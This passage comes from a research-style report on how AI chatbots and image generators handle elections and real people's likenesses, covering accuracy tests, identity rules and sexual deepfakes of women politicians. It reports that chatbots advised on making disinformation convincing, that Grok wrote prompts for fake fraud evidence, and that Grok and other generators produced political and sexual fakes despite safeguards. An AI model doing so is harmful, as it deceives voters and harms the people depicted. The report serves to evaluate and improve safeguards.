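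These scores rate policy documents and are a poor guide to how the chatbots behave. Gemini had the lowest error rate in Ekō's test despite its scattered policies, and Grok, with no identifiable policy, made errors as often as ChatGPT. The review is more useful for showing how little a Brazilian voter or official could find out in advance. It did not cover what the same companies had promised voters in other countries, so it cannot show that Brazil got worse treatment.

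The same limitation applies to a test of Facebook, where Meta uses AI to screen advertisements before they run. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026), published about five weeks before the vote, describes how researchers submitted 15 advertisements in Brazilian Portuguese. Fourteen contained disinformation, such as false voting information or claims that Lula would steal the election, and one was neutral. The researchers scheduled the advertisements for a future date so they could cancel them before anyone saw them.

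| Facebook's decision | Advertisements with disinformation | Neutral advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8 | 0 |
| Stopped until the advertiser confirmed its identity | 6 | 1 |
| Rejected as disinformation | 0 | 0 |

Facebook accepted eight of the 14 false advertisements, including one that urged people not to vote so that the military could take power. It stopped the neutral advertisement for the same reason as the other six false ones, which suggests that the system had recognised a political topic and had not detected anything false. It also recognised politics inconsistently, since the eight advertisements it accepted were clearly about the election.

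Amnesty International used an account with an unconfirmed identity, so the test does not show whether Facebook would still have accepted the six false advertisements after the advertiser confirmed its identity. Amnesty calls on Meta to provide enough staff and resources for moderation in Brazilian Portuguese, which may well be necessary. The test shows that Facebook's filter is weak in Brazil, but it had no English version aimed at American voters, so it does not show whether the filter is weaker in Brazil than elsewhere.

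### Comparing Brazil with the United States

American voters also get many wrong answers. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. They asked each model 20 questions about each of ten US states, in both English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen questions per state were practical, such as whether a voter can vote by mail. The other five contained a false or misleading claim, for instance about noncitizens voting.

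| Result, all six models | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Practical questions: accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Practical questions: incomplete or unclear | 16% | about 27% |
| Practical questions: outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |
| False claims: refuted | 91% | 89% |

Every model did worse in Spanish than in English, which is good evidence of a language gap because the country, the models and the questions were the same. GPT-5.5's share of accurate and complete answers fell only from 89% to 82%, while the share for Muse Spark, the model behind Meta AI, fell from 61% to 38%. Most of the decline came from omissions. Spanish answers often gave the right basic fact but left out a deadline or an exception, such as the option to cast a provisional ballot without the required identification. Only 42% of the Spanish answers about whether people could vote by mail were accurate and complete,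 35 percentage points lower than in English.

The gap nearly disappeared when the user brought up a false claim. In both languages, the models refuted about nine in ten such claims and hardly ever agreed with them. Resistance to false claims about elections, the safeguard most like a guardrail, therefore carried over to Spanish much better than practical knowledge did. However, an AI model graded these answers, and people checked 5% of them. The Spanish answers were also harder to check, since one in six had no linked source, compared with about 3% in English.

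The researchers tested five of the six models through APIs with web search on, so their results may miss safeguards that exist only in the consumer products, as Gemini's election filter did in 2024. They asked each question only once. They also chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, also found that chatbots firmly resisted conspiracy theories but were unreliable on details. In an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the center said researchers had posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and repeatedly pushed the chatbots to agree. Every chatbot disputed every theory, but half of all answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad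 citation, and a third contained a factual error.

The chatbots were less careful when the researchers asked for help producing disinformation. All gave advice on making false content convincing. Most then refused to write 100 prompts for generating fake evidence of election fraud, but Grok wrote them. The chatbots were also very bad at recognising AI-generated pictures, including their own. In a similar case in Brazil, AFP reported that Grok described a fake picture of Flávio Bolsonaro with a banker under investigation as real and supplied a date for the meeting.

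A reader who saw only the Brazilian tests might conclude that chatbots neglect Brazilian voters. The American results make that conclusion much less secure.

| Test | Voters | What counted as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITS Rio, May 2026 | Brazil | Clear factual error | 4% |
| Ekō, in Lopes | Brazil | Partly or wholly incorrect | 8–24%, by chatbot |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | US | Outdated or wrong | 12% |
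| de la Fuente and colleagues, Spanish | US | Outdated or wrong | 18% |
| Brennan Center, in Hendrix | US | Any factual error | about 33% |

The lowest figure is Brazilian and the highest is American, but the rows are not comparable. ITS Rio mostly asked who the best candidate was, which gives a chatbot fewer chances to get a date or a legal rule wrong. The American practical questions were about detailed state laws, some of which had changed within the previous two years, while Brazil runs its elections under national rules. The Brennan Center's questions were about conspiracy theories. The studies also used different chatbots and different standards for what counted as wrong.

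To find a gap between the countries, researchers would need to ask the same chatbots equivalent questions in the same week and grade the answers by the same standard. They would also have to separate the effect of country from that of language, for example by asking about the Brazilian election in English and the American one in Portuguese. Romano and colleagues did this for two elections in 2024, but measured only whether Copilot's filter activated, not whether the answers were right.

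Chatbots plausibly give less complete election answers in Portuguese than in English, though this is an inference. According to a guide for journalists by ITS Rio, developers train models mostly on English text, and the models' information about Brazilian elections is weak, especially at the local level. Within the US, chatbots were less accurate in Spanish than in English. The tests above also don't cover any language with little digital text. In African languages, models often gave off-target replies to harmful requests, so a voter asking about polling places in Yoruba might well get no usable answer. Only a test with election questions could establish how often this happens.

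Even if chatbots often make errors, voters may not be better off without them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and searching the web had about the same effect. The institute tested people in one country during one election, so the result may not apply where the model has less information or where good websites are scarce.

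### Local parties and little-known candidates

Within a country, chatbots may serve supporters of large national parties better than supporters of small local ones. Erikson reports that the Dutch data protection authority found signs of this before the March 2026 municipal elections, when chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones.

The likely cause is a lack of information. A party that runs in one town gets little press coverage and may publish only a short programme. If a voter's main concern is a bypass that only the local party opposes, a chatbot with no information about that party's position will suggest a national party with roughly similar views, even if no one designed it to favour national parties.

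Chatbots can also have difficulty matching voters to national parties. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the same authority found that popular chatbots recommended two of 15 parties far too often and rarely recommended centrist parties. For Hungary's 2026 election, Liberties' preliminary report *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of beliefs that matched the parties' positions and asked for voting advice or a percentage match with each party. It concluded that neither system gave reliable guidance. So a poor match for a local party does not by itself prove unfair treatment. The Dutch study of the municipal elections is stronger evidence because it found a significant difference between local and national parties.

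In Brazil, the chatbots rarely mentioned presidential candidates with little support in the polls, such as Samara Martins and Rui Costa Pimenta. ITS Rio attributes this to a tendency to concentrate on the front-runners in the sources the chatbots used. One of the questions asked who the candidates were, and a list that leaves out the smaller parties is a wrong answer to that question, though some selection would be reasonable in a summary of the race. ITS Rio planned to include candidates for Congress, who are far more numerous and mostly less well known, in later rounds.

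A ban on recommendations would only partly solve this problem. It could stop a chatbot from steering voters towards a famous candidate, but it would not give the chatbot information about an obscure one. A chatbot that follows the ban by sending people to the electoral court's official list treats candidates more equally than one that compiles its own list from news coverage. DeepSeek sent people to the official list more often in May than in March, and its share of answers with rankings halved over the same period.

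Chatbots could also protect voters less well against lies about obscure subjects. In the American tests, the models were best at refuting specific fraud allegations that journalists had already checked, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to new or very local claims. Fact-checkers may never examine a rumour that a town council candidate has withdrawn, for example, in which case a chatbot would have only the rumour's own sources to draw on. The models also had trouble with some familiar subjects. Five of the six failed to refute a misleading claim about the illegal collection of ballots in North Carolina.

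## Do image generators protect famous people better than less famous ones?

A chatbot with little information about an obscure candidate serves her badly, for instance by leaving her off a list. With image generators, obscurity can protect her, because a model trained on few pictures of someone usually cannot draw a recognisable face from the name. Her protection therefore depends on both how often the generator refuses to depict her and how closely the image resembles her when it doesn't refuse.

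### Three rules for pictures of real people

A company can block images of all real people, block only images of people on a list of specific people, or allow images of anyone who has not opted out.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What the company must do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket refusal | Anyone the system detects as real | Tell real people from invented ones | Blocks satire, news illustrations and users' pictures of themselves |
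| Identity list | The people the company has listed | Decide who is prominent enough | Leaves out everyone else and can block namesakes |
| Opt-out | People who have asked | Match names and faces to the requests it has received | Puts the work on the person depicted |

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a named town councillor shaking hands with a property developer. A generator that refuses to depict any real person would protect her as much as it protects a president, but one that blocks only a list of prominent people would almost certainly leave her out. Under an opt-out system, neither she nor the president is protected until someone files a request.

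Companies usually combine these rules with others about content. A ban on violent pictures, for example, should protect the councillor even if she isn't on any list. The handshake picture is harder to block, because nothing in it is harmful unless the viewer knows who she is.

### OpenAI's change of rule in 2025

OpenAI used to refuse almost all requests for images of politicians. In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, asked four image generators for misleading election pictures. ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every prompt about candidates, according to Verdict, a technology news site. During that year's US campaign, OpenAI also removed the names of elected officials from some prompts before passing them to DALL-E 3, which made the images less likely to resemble those officials without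 refusing the requests.

OpenAI changed its rule on public figures in March 2025 with the image generator in GPT-4o, whose risks it described in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, OpenAI said it was "not blocking the capability to generate adult public figures". It applied the same safeguards to them as to people in uploaded photographs, including blocks on violent, hateful and erotic pictures. Public figures could also opt out of being depicted. OpenAI still tried to block all photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18.

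Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave the reasons that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). Jang wrote that the company wanted its policies to apply equally to everyone regardless of "status" and did not want to judge who was "important enough". Jang also argued that broad restrictions always feel safest but undervalue everyday benefits such as humour.

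Someone who compiles an identity list has to decide whether a regional minister in India, or a candidate for mayor of a mid-sized city, is important enough to include. Staff at an American company would probably recognise more American names than Indian ones, so their list could make protection uneven between countries as well as between more and less famous people.

But an opt-out favors people who have staff or lawyers. A person has to learn that it exists, find the form, and repeat this at every other company that offers one. A film star's lawyers or a senator's staff can do this routinely, while a first-time council candidate may have no staff. In *ChatGPT celebrity deepfakes are going viral* (2025), published soon after the launch, BGR asked where the opt-out list was, how people could join it, and why OpenAI had not announced it beforehand. Two weeks later, the University of Technology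 Sydney (2025) noted that politicians seemed either to have decided not to opt out or not to know they could. If politicians with offices and advisers missed the option, less prominent people very likely did too.

The opt-out is still fairer than an identity list in one respect, because a council candidate can apply for it. Jang described it as open to "anyone who can be depicted by our models", although one reader asked in the comments what this meant for "normal" figures. OpenAI did not mention the opt-out list in its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, so the cards don't show how many people have used it or how prominent they are.

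For video, OpenAI chose nearly the opposite rule, Sora's opt-in. It attributed the difference to the risks of "hyperrealistic video and audio", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI warned that the greater realism of ChatGPT Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing political and sexual deepfakes. That makes it harder to defend requiring consent for video but only offering an opt-out for realistic still images.

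### Sony AI's test of 14 image generators

The largest comparison by fame comes from Sony AI, a research division of Sony. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 11 commercial and three open image generators in March 2026. They measured how often the systems refused to produce celebrities, fictional characters and company logos, and how often the systems produced something recognisable.

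The test covered 201 "entities", but only 46 were real people, mostly actors, musicians, entrepreneurs and artists, such as Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and the Korean actor Park Bo-gum. The team wrote nine prompts for each entity, three that gave the name and six that only described the appearance, for a total of 1,809. A typical prompt was "A depiction of Daniel Craig (real-life celebrity - Actor)". The team counted a refusal when a system returned an error code for content moderation, and used a separate AI model, Qwen3-VL, to judge whether each picture showed a recognisable person, character or logo.

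These requests were harmless apart from the use of the likeness, so the test shows whether a system enforces any identity rule, but not whether it would block a picture of Craig committing a crime.

The team divided the entities by region and by how well known they were within it.

| Comparison | Refusals | Recognisable results |
|---|---|---|
| Better-known entities, relative to less-known ones | 1.2 times as frequent | 1.7 times as frequent |
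| Eastern entities, relative to Western ones | Similar | Similar |

Hoag and colleagues had expected a larger difference in refusals, because companies that use lists of blocked names would probably start with the most famous people. The average refusal rate across all 14 systems was 12%, so a ratio of 1.2 means a gap of only about two percentage points, roughly 13% against 11%.

Refusal rates varied widely between companies. The three open models, which the team ran on its own computers, refused nothing. Stability AI's commercial systems refused about 1% of prompts, and Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about 50%. Titan, Amazon's Nova Canvas and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity or a character, so their protection extended beyond a handful of superstars. Most of the prompts containing names that they accepted were for logos.

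The wording of the prompts may have helped protect the less-known actors, however. Each prompt that named a person also called them a "real-life celebrity", and Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that such details may have triggered more refusals. For a less-known actor, the label gives a filter information it might otherwise lack. Someone making a fake picture of a councillor has no reason to add the label, so the refusal gap could be wider in ordinary use.

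Other features of the test also make the comparison less precise. The team used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to list the less mainstream entities, so none of them is truly obscure. The four groups by region and fame contain 2,160 prompts in total, but the test had only 1,809, so some entities counted in more than one group. If any entity counted as both better and less known, the overlap would have pulled the ratios towards 1. The ratio of 1.7 for recognisable results may instead be too high, because Qwen3-VL probably recognises famous subjects more easily.

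Celebrities, the real people among the five categories, had the second-lowest refusal rate and by far the lowest rate of recognisable pictures. When a prompt described a celebrity without naming them, the systems on average rarely refused but also rarely produced a likeness.

| Kind of description | Celebrities: refusals | Celebrities: recognisable | Superheroes and villains: refusals | Superheroes and villains: recognisable |
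|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 60 words | 6% | 8% | 15% | 48% |
| Keywords | 4% | 7% | 15% | 47% |

Describing Wonder Woman's costume is enough to identify her, but describing a person's face seldom is. The description of Craig mentioned short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jawline, which would fit many men. Hoag and colleagues add that companies may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their faces in the output, partly because of privacy law. An image generator may therefore produce few likenesses of someone because the prompt was vague or the company added a safeguard, as well as because it had too few pictures to learn from.

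Google's results suggest that published rules are an unreliable guide to what an image generator will refuse. The company's guidelines describe celebrity filters, but Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused more than about 5% of prompts in only one category, superheroes and villains. Google may apply the filters only to some kinds of picture, or customers' settings may affect them, but a celebrity who read the guidelines would probably have expected more refusals.

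### Protection by obscurity

An image model learns what a named person looks like from captioned pictures. If its training data contained thousands of pictures of a president and two of a councillor, it can draw the president from the name but will invent a face for the councillor. This makes the councillor safer for now, but the protection is accidental, and no policy guarantees it.

Two separate chances determine the result:

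chance of a recognisable picture = (1 − refusal rate) × chance of a likeness when the system draws

In Sony AI's tests, the systems refused an average of roughly 13% of requests for pictures of better-known entities and 11% for less-known ones. Refusals alone would therefore have made recognisable pictures of the better-known entities slightly less common. They were 1.7 times as common because the systems drew those entities more accurately, or because Qwen3-VL recognised them more easily.

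Suppose users send an image generator 100 requests for fake pictures of each of three politicians taking a bribe. Only one of them, the president, is on the company's identity list.

| Invented case | Refusals | Pictures drawn | Likeness when drawn | Recognisable fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, name only | 60 | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Member of parliament, name only | 10 | 90 | 70% | 63 |
| Town councillor, name only | 10 | 90 | 2% | about 2 |
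| President, with a photograph | 60 | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Member of parliament, with a photograph | 10 | 90 | 90% | 81 |
| Town councillor, with a photograph | 10 | 90 | 90% | 81 |

When users supply only names, the councillor seems to be the best protected of the three, although the guardrail refuses only 10 requests about her. The member of parliament is the least protected, being famous enough for the model to draw but not famous enough to be on the guardrail's list. When users supply a photograph, fakes of the councillor rise from about two to 81 and she has less than half the president's protection, so a test that used only names would be misleading about her.

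Photographs of minor politicians are easy to find because candidates put them on leaflets and websites. An image generator can recognise a president's face, but when it receives a photograph of a councillor, it usually cannot tell whether the person is the user, a friend of the user or a stranger who has not consented. If a company blocked every edit of an unfamiliar face, people could no longer edit pictures of themselves.

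OpenAI examines the photograph and the request together for signs of a malicious edit. This should protect obscure people fairly well when the scene would be harmful whoever appeared in it, as with graphic violence. It is likely to work less well when the harm depends on the person's role. For example, a picture of a woman accepting an envelope from a builder could suggest bribery if she chairs the planning committee, but would look innocent if she were a private customer. OpenAI does not report a separate result for such pictures. It groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire and other subjects in a miscellaneous category, where 1.64% of test prompts produced a picture that broke its rules and would have reached the user.

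Improvements in image generators also weaken the protection that comes from being obscure. ChatGPT Images 2.5 keeps more of a picture's details when it changes the setting or composition, which is useful for family photographs but also makes fakes more convincing. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can use live web searches in its thinking mode, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for that system. These searches could in principle supply information about a person missing from the training data, though OpenAI's filters would still check the request and the result.

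Obscurity also doesn't protect people from forged documents. A fake resignation letter from a councillor needs her name and a plausible letterhead, but not her face. Image generators used to garble text, which made such forgeries hard to produce, but newer ones can write legibly.

### Tests with politicians and elections

In October 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review published the results, including those below.

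| System | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Sora | Nobody, unless the person had agreed to let others use their likeness |
| ChatGPT | About half of the fifteen, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York |
| Gemini | Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and Andrew Cuomo, among others, after Google loosened its rules that month |
| Meta AI | Everyone except Taylor Swift, though its picture of Zohran Mamdani was inaccurate |
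| Grok | Everyone, though its picture of Mamdani was inaccurate |

Mamdani seems to have been protected by his obscurity. Neither Meta AI nor Grok refused to depict him, but both failed to produce an accurate likeness, probably because he had become nationally known only a few months earlier and the models had been trained on few pictures of him. He won the election the following month, and any model trained on later news will have been trained on far more pictures of him. A rising politician can therefore lose this protection just as fakes of them become more valuable.

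Meta AI refused to depict only one person, a pop star with ample legal resources, and depicted politicians freely. This may suggest that identity rules favour people who can press a company for protection, but one refusal cannot establish Meta's reason. The test also cannot show whether obscure politicians would be less protected in a damaging scene, because all fifteen people were well known and a protest is a fairly innocent setting.

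Google's systems grew more permissive in the same period. In *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) tested Nano Banana Pro for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They asked it for pictures supporting 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands, and it produced pictures for all 30. Because it refused none of the requests, the test showed no extra protection for famous people.

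Such results can change quickly, as the Brennan Center's 2026 tests show. In the spring, its researchers asked six image generators for fake pictures of election events and documents, such as a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box or a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. Every system produced convincing fakes. The researchers repeated the requests in October, and *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company had made real improvements by then.

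Only OpenAI had improved its election safeguards. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT now answered requests for scenes of election fraud with cartoons, whereas it had occasionally produced realistic fakes before. Meta AI had got worse, producing a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Gemini still added an invisible watermark and that the remaining systems changed little.

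These tests did not use the likenesses of named politicians, so they don't directly measure the effect of fame. They do show that comparing a president tested in April with a councillor tested in October can be misleading. They also show that refusals are hard to count, because some pictures are neither a refusal nor the fake the user wanted. Ahmed found that systems often drew most of a requested scene but quietly left out the incriminating detail, for instance by replacing ballots with ordinary mail.

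A week before the midterm elections, OpenAI did much worse in a test about candidates. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that the company's new image generator produced pictures supporting false claims about candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center had praised ChatGPT's progress days earlier. Both findings can be right, because a safeguard that blocks scenes of ballot fraud may not block a fake picture that embarrasses a candidate.

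ChatGPT may now block fake images of election fraud more reliably than fake images of candidates, a reversal since 2024. In that year's test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, ChatGPT Plus blocked every prompt about candidates but produced some misleading pictures of voters and ballots. In October 2026, ChatGPT turned fraud scenes into cartoons but usually produced the fakes of candidates that NewsGuard requested. The tests used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but weaker protection for candidates would be expected after OpenAI stopped blocking images of adult public figures.

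NewsGuard's figure also differs greatly from OpenAI's own. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, 0.35% of political prompts produced a violating picture that would have reached the user with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. NewsGuard may have tested a later version or used more effective prompts. The figures probably also differ because the two organizations defined failure differently. OpenAI counted pictures that broke its policy and graded 90.4% of the results as safe, whereas NewsGuard counted pictures that supported a false claim. A realistic picture of a candidate in an invented but ordinary scene could pass OpenAI's test and fail NewsGuard's. Neither figure separates sitting senators from first-time House candidates, whose faces a model is much less likely to have learned.

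## How well are women politicians protected from sexual deepfakes?

Almost all the politicians whom researchers have linked to sexual deepfakes are women. A sexual deepfake is a synthetic sexual image or video of a real person made without their consent, which laws and policies usually call non-consensual intimate imagery. In July 2026, the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation searched for the names of 5,872 members of the EU's national parliaments on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures of celebrities or covert photographs of women in public life. The search linked 138 women and nine men to such material (Shultz, 2026, *Who Gets Deepfaked?*), or 7.3% of the women and 0.2% of the men (Saliou, 2026, *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques*). The imbalance was similar in the US Congress, at nearly one in six women and one in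 386 men, according to the American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*.

Shultz also estimated how much of the European gap remained after allowing for age, migration background, political orientation, seniority and national law. The measure was an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (women with exposure ÷ women without) ÷ (men with exposure ÷ men without)

The audit covered roughly 1,890 women and 3,980 men, and the rate among women was about 35 times the rate among men. Adjusting for other factors lowered the ratio only to 33, so those factors explain very little of the gap. Because only nine men were affected, the exact ratio is uncertain, but chance could not plausibly produce a difference this large.

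### Images, links and leftover search results

"Exposure" in these audits covers much more than fake images. In late September, the think tank searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) linked deepfake pornography to 50 members, 46 of them women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The table shows the search results.

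| Type of exposure | Members |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images that are still online | 8 |
| A "gateway" page, which puts the member's biography or portrait next to a link to an undressing app | 22 |
| A live page about the member, source pictures or a request in a forum | 11 |
| A search result whose content nobody can now find | 37 |
| A search result from a website that the authorities have shut down | 26 |

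The rows add up to more than 50 because a member can appear in several. The last two rows count leftover search results, which affected 46 of the 50. Only eight members, all women, appeared in sexual images that were still online, or about 3% of the women in the Parliament. Some news reports missed this distinction. EFE's *Una de cada seis eurodiputadas, afectadas por contenido pornográfico 'deepfake' en línea* (2026) said that all 50 had appeared in fake pornography.

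The national audit also counted both deepfakes that researchers found directly and leftover search results. Rochel (2026), in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes*, reports that the researchers found fake sexual images or videos directly in 38 cases. Nearly all of these must have shown women, because eight of the nine men appeared only in leftover search results. The gender gap therefore doesn't depend on the broad definition, although the headline rates do.

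The weaker categories can still harm women. A gateway page gives a stranger both a woman's photograph and a tool for making a deepfake, and a search result can damage her reputation after the image is gone. But some leftover results may never have had an image behind them, since websites misuse officials' names to attract search traffic. Others may refer to a different person with the same name. When Shultz tested the search with 100 invented names, seven matched real adult performers. Shultz presumably discarded such matches among the real politicians, but they are harder to spot in a leftover search result than on a page with a portrait.

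### More visible women attract more attacks

Among the women in the national parliaments, Shultz found substantially higher exposure for current and former cabinet ministers and party leaders. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) likewise reports that women in visible political roles face more sexualised attacks.

This finding is less certain than the gender gap. Shultz's blog post, also called *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, describes preliminary results for about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies, in which seniority did little to predict who was deepfaked. Searching by name may also overrepresent famous politicians, because people are more likely to label a fake image with a name that others will look up. These audits cover only politicians in national or European office, not town councillors or unsuccessful candidates.

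Higher exposure may also reflect more attempts rather than weaker protection. To find out whether less prominent women are less protected, researchers have to look at what happens after someone makes or posts an image.

### Press coverage and Meta's automatic blocking

The most detailed evidence comes from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) compares two AI-generated nude images, one resembling an Indian public figure and the other an American one. The Board did not describe either woman as a politician, but the same rules and systems would apply to politicians.

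Meta removed the American image automatically because another user had already posted an identical picture. Meta's specialists had judged that picture to break the rules, and the company had added it to a bank of known images. Such a bank stores a hash, a string of data calculated from each picture. The system can remove a new upload with a matching hash without waiting for a report.

A user reported the Indian image, but nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it and the image stayed on Instagram. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case, and added it to the bank only after the Board asked why it had not. Meta said it had relied on media reports when it added the American image to the bank, and that there had been none about the Indian one.

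This difference can harm people whom the press ignores. Suppose 30 accounts post the same fake image of a council candidate. If the image is in the bank, the system can remove all 30 copies. If it isn't, she or her friends may have to find and report each copy, and some reports may expire unread. Meta is cautious because a wrong entry in the bank would remove harmless pictures everywhere. But using press coverage to decide which images to add favours people who are already famous.

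Both women were public figures, but they came from different countries, and the image in the American case broke an additional rule on sexual activity. Because the cases are not a matched test, they show how unequal protection can arise but not how often it does.

The Oversight Board's 2026 decision *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* is closer to the situation of an unknown candidate, because it concerned a woman who was not a public figure. The Board connected the case with Colombia, Mexico and Peru. An Instagram user had posted a short, sexualised video of the woman that was reportedly AI-generated. Meta's automated system flagged it the next day and two users reported it, but nobody reviewed it. One of those users, a friend of the woman, told the Board that the video impersonated her and that she had already closed her account.

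When Meta's specialists finally reviewed the video, they left it up but restricted it to adults. They said they had no indication that the woman in it was "a real person", because she had not reported it herself. If she had, Meta would have counted the video as a violation. The Board overturned the decision.

Meta told the Oversight Board that it applies the same signals of non-consent to public and non-public figures. Besides a report from the person depicted, these signals include media reports, law-enforcement records and captions that suggest revenge. In practice this favours well-known politicians, because a journalist is much more likely to write about a fake image of a minister than one of a shop assistant standing for the council. The Board concluded that people who are not public figures had only one effective route, which was to report the content themselves, and that public figures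 had better ways to report. Meta's special form for intimate images was available only to residents of Texas and Florida.

The Board chooses cases that raise difficult questions, so its decisions cannot show how often moderation fails. They support the view that less prominent women are less protected on Meta's platforms once an image has been posted. This is partly because Meta relies on evidence that famous people have and others lack.

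The danger from a deepfake also depends on the country. Experts told the Board that many platforms define sexual harm in Western terms, focusing on nudity and sexual acts. In some conservative communities, a fake picture of a fully clothed woman with a man can lead to violence against her. Witness, a human rights organisation, gave the example of a fake picture of a Bangladeshi politician in a bikini. A filter that detects only nudity would treat that picture the same way in Dhaka and Copenhagen, although the danger to the woman could be very different.

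### A candidate in Galway

Gráinne Seoige stood for the Irish parliament in Galway West in 2024. During the campaign, people circulated an AI-generated pornographic image of her on WhatsApp. According to Elect Her's *Women politics and AI*, she tried to suppress what had happened and keep campaigning, and later described how hard it was to identify those responsible and get effective action.

Seoige was a first-time candidate but already a well-known broadcaster. Her case suggests that fame offers little help when an image spreads through private messages. WhatsApp encrypts these messages, so Meta cannot compare the pictures in them with an image bank, and a search like Agora's, which covers public websites, would not find them either. Local candidates may well face such attacks more often than the audits imply, because an image needs to reach only a few hundred people to affect a local race.

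### Grok's failure in early 2026

Safeguards in an image generator can stop people from making sexual deepfakes. Those in Grok, the chatbot that xAI has built into the social network X, were weak. In December 2025, xAI gave Grok the ability to edit pictures, and users began asking it in public posts to undress people in photographs on X, where other users could see the results.

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated about three million sexualised images, including images of men and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, and the Center applied that 65% share to an estimated 4.6 million images.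 The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi notes that the Center did not say how many of these images were non-consensual, so three million is not a count of sexual deepfakes.

The companies introduced restrictions in January, but tests soon showed that these were incomplete.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction or test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | xAI limited image generation on X to paying users | The separate Grok app remained open to everyone |
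| 14 January | X announced technical restrictions | A mid-January analysis still found explicit images |
| 3 February | Nine Reuters reporters published a test of the new curbs | Grok still sometimes sexualised people who, the reporters told it, had not consented |
| 19 February to 27 March | Researchers sampled public conversations with Grok | About 3% of those with a generated image contained a sexual deepfake |

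xAI limited Grok's image generation after an uproar over sexualised content, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Grok still produced such images at times, according to Desmarais's *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) and Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that X blocked sexualised images in Grok's public posts and added further limits in unspecified places "where such content is illegal". Women in countries where it is legal could therefore have had less protection from the same system.

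The last entry comes from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). The researchers collected about two million public conversations and used an AI model to examine 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. One of them checked every conversation the model flagged and confirmed 1,526 (about 3%) in which a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had complied. The Center counted all sexualised images, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people, so the fall from 65% to 3% does not measure how well the restrictions worked. Their sample also leaves out private use of Grok and images that had disappeared from X.

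About 81% of the targets appeared to be women. Celebrities made up 23.9%, content creators 25.1% and private individuals 22.7%, and politicians were among the rest. These shares are rough because the AI model that assigned the roles was right only 52% of the time in a check, but private individuals were clearly a substantial group.

Men may have had weaker protection from Grok than women after the restrictions. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok readily removed the clothing from pictures a reporter for The Verge uploaded of himself. This was only one man's test, and the "maybe" in the title is justified, since Fontana and colleagues later found many female targets. Their data can't show which sex Grok refused to undress more often, because they kept only conversations in which it had produced an image. Even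 if women suffer most of the harm, rules designed around them could leave everyone else less protected.

### Tools that have no guardrails

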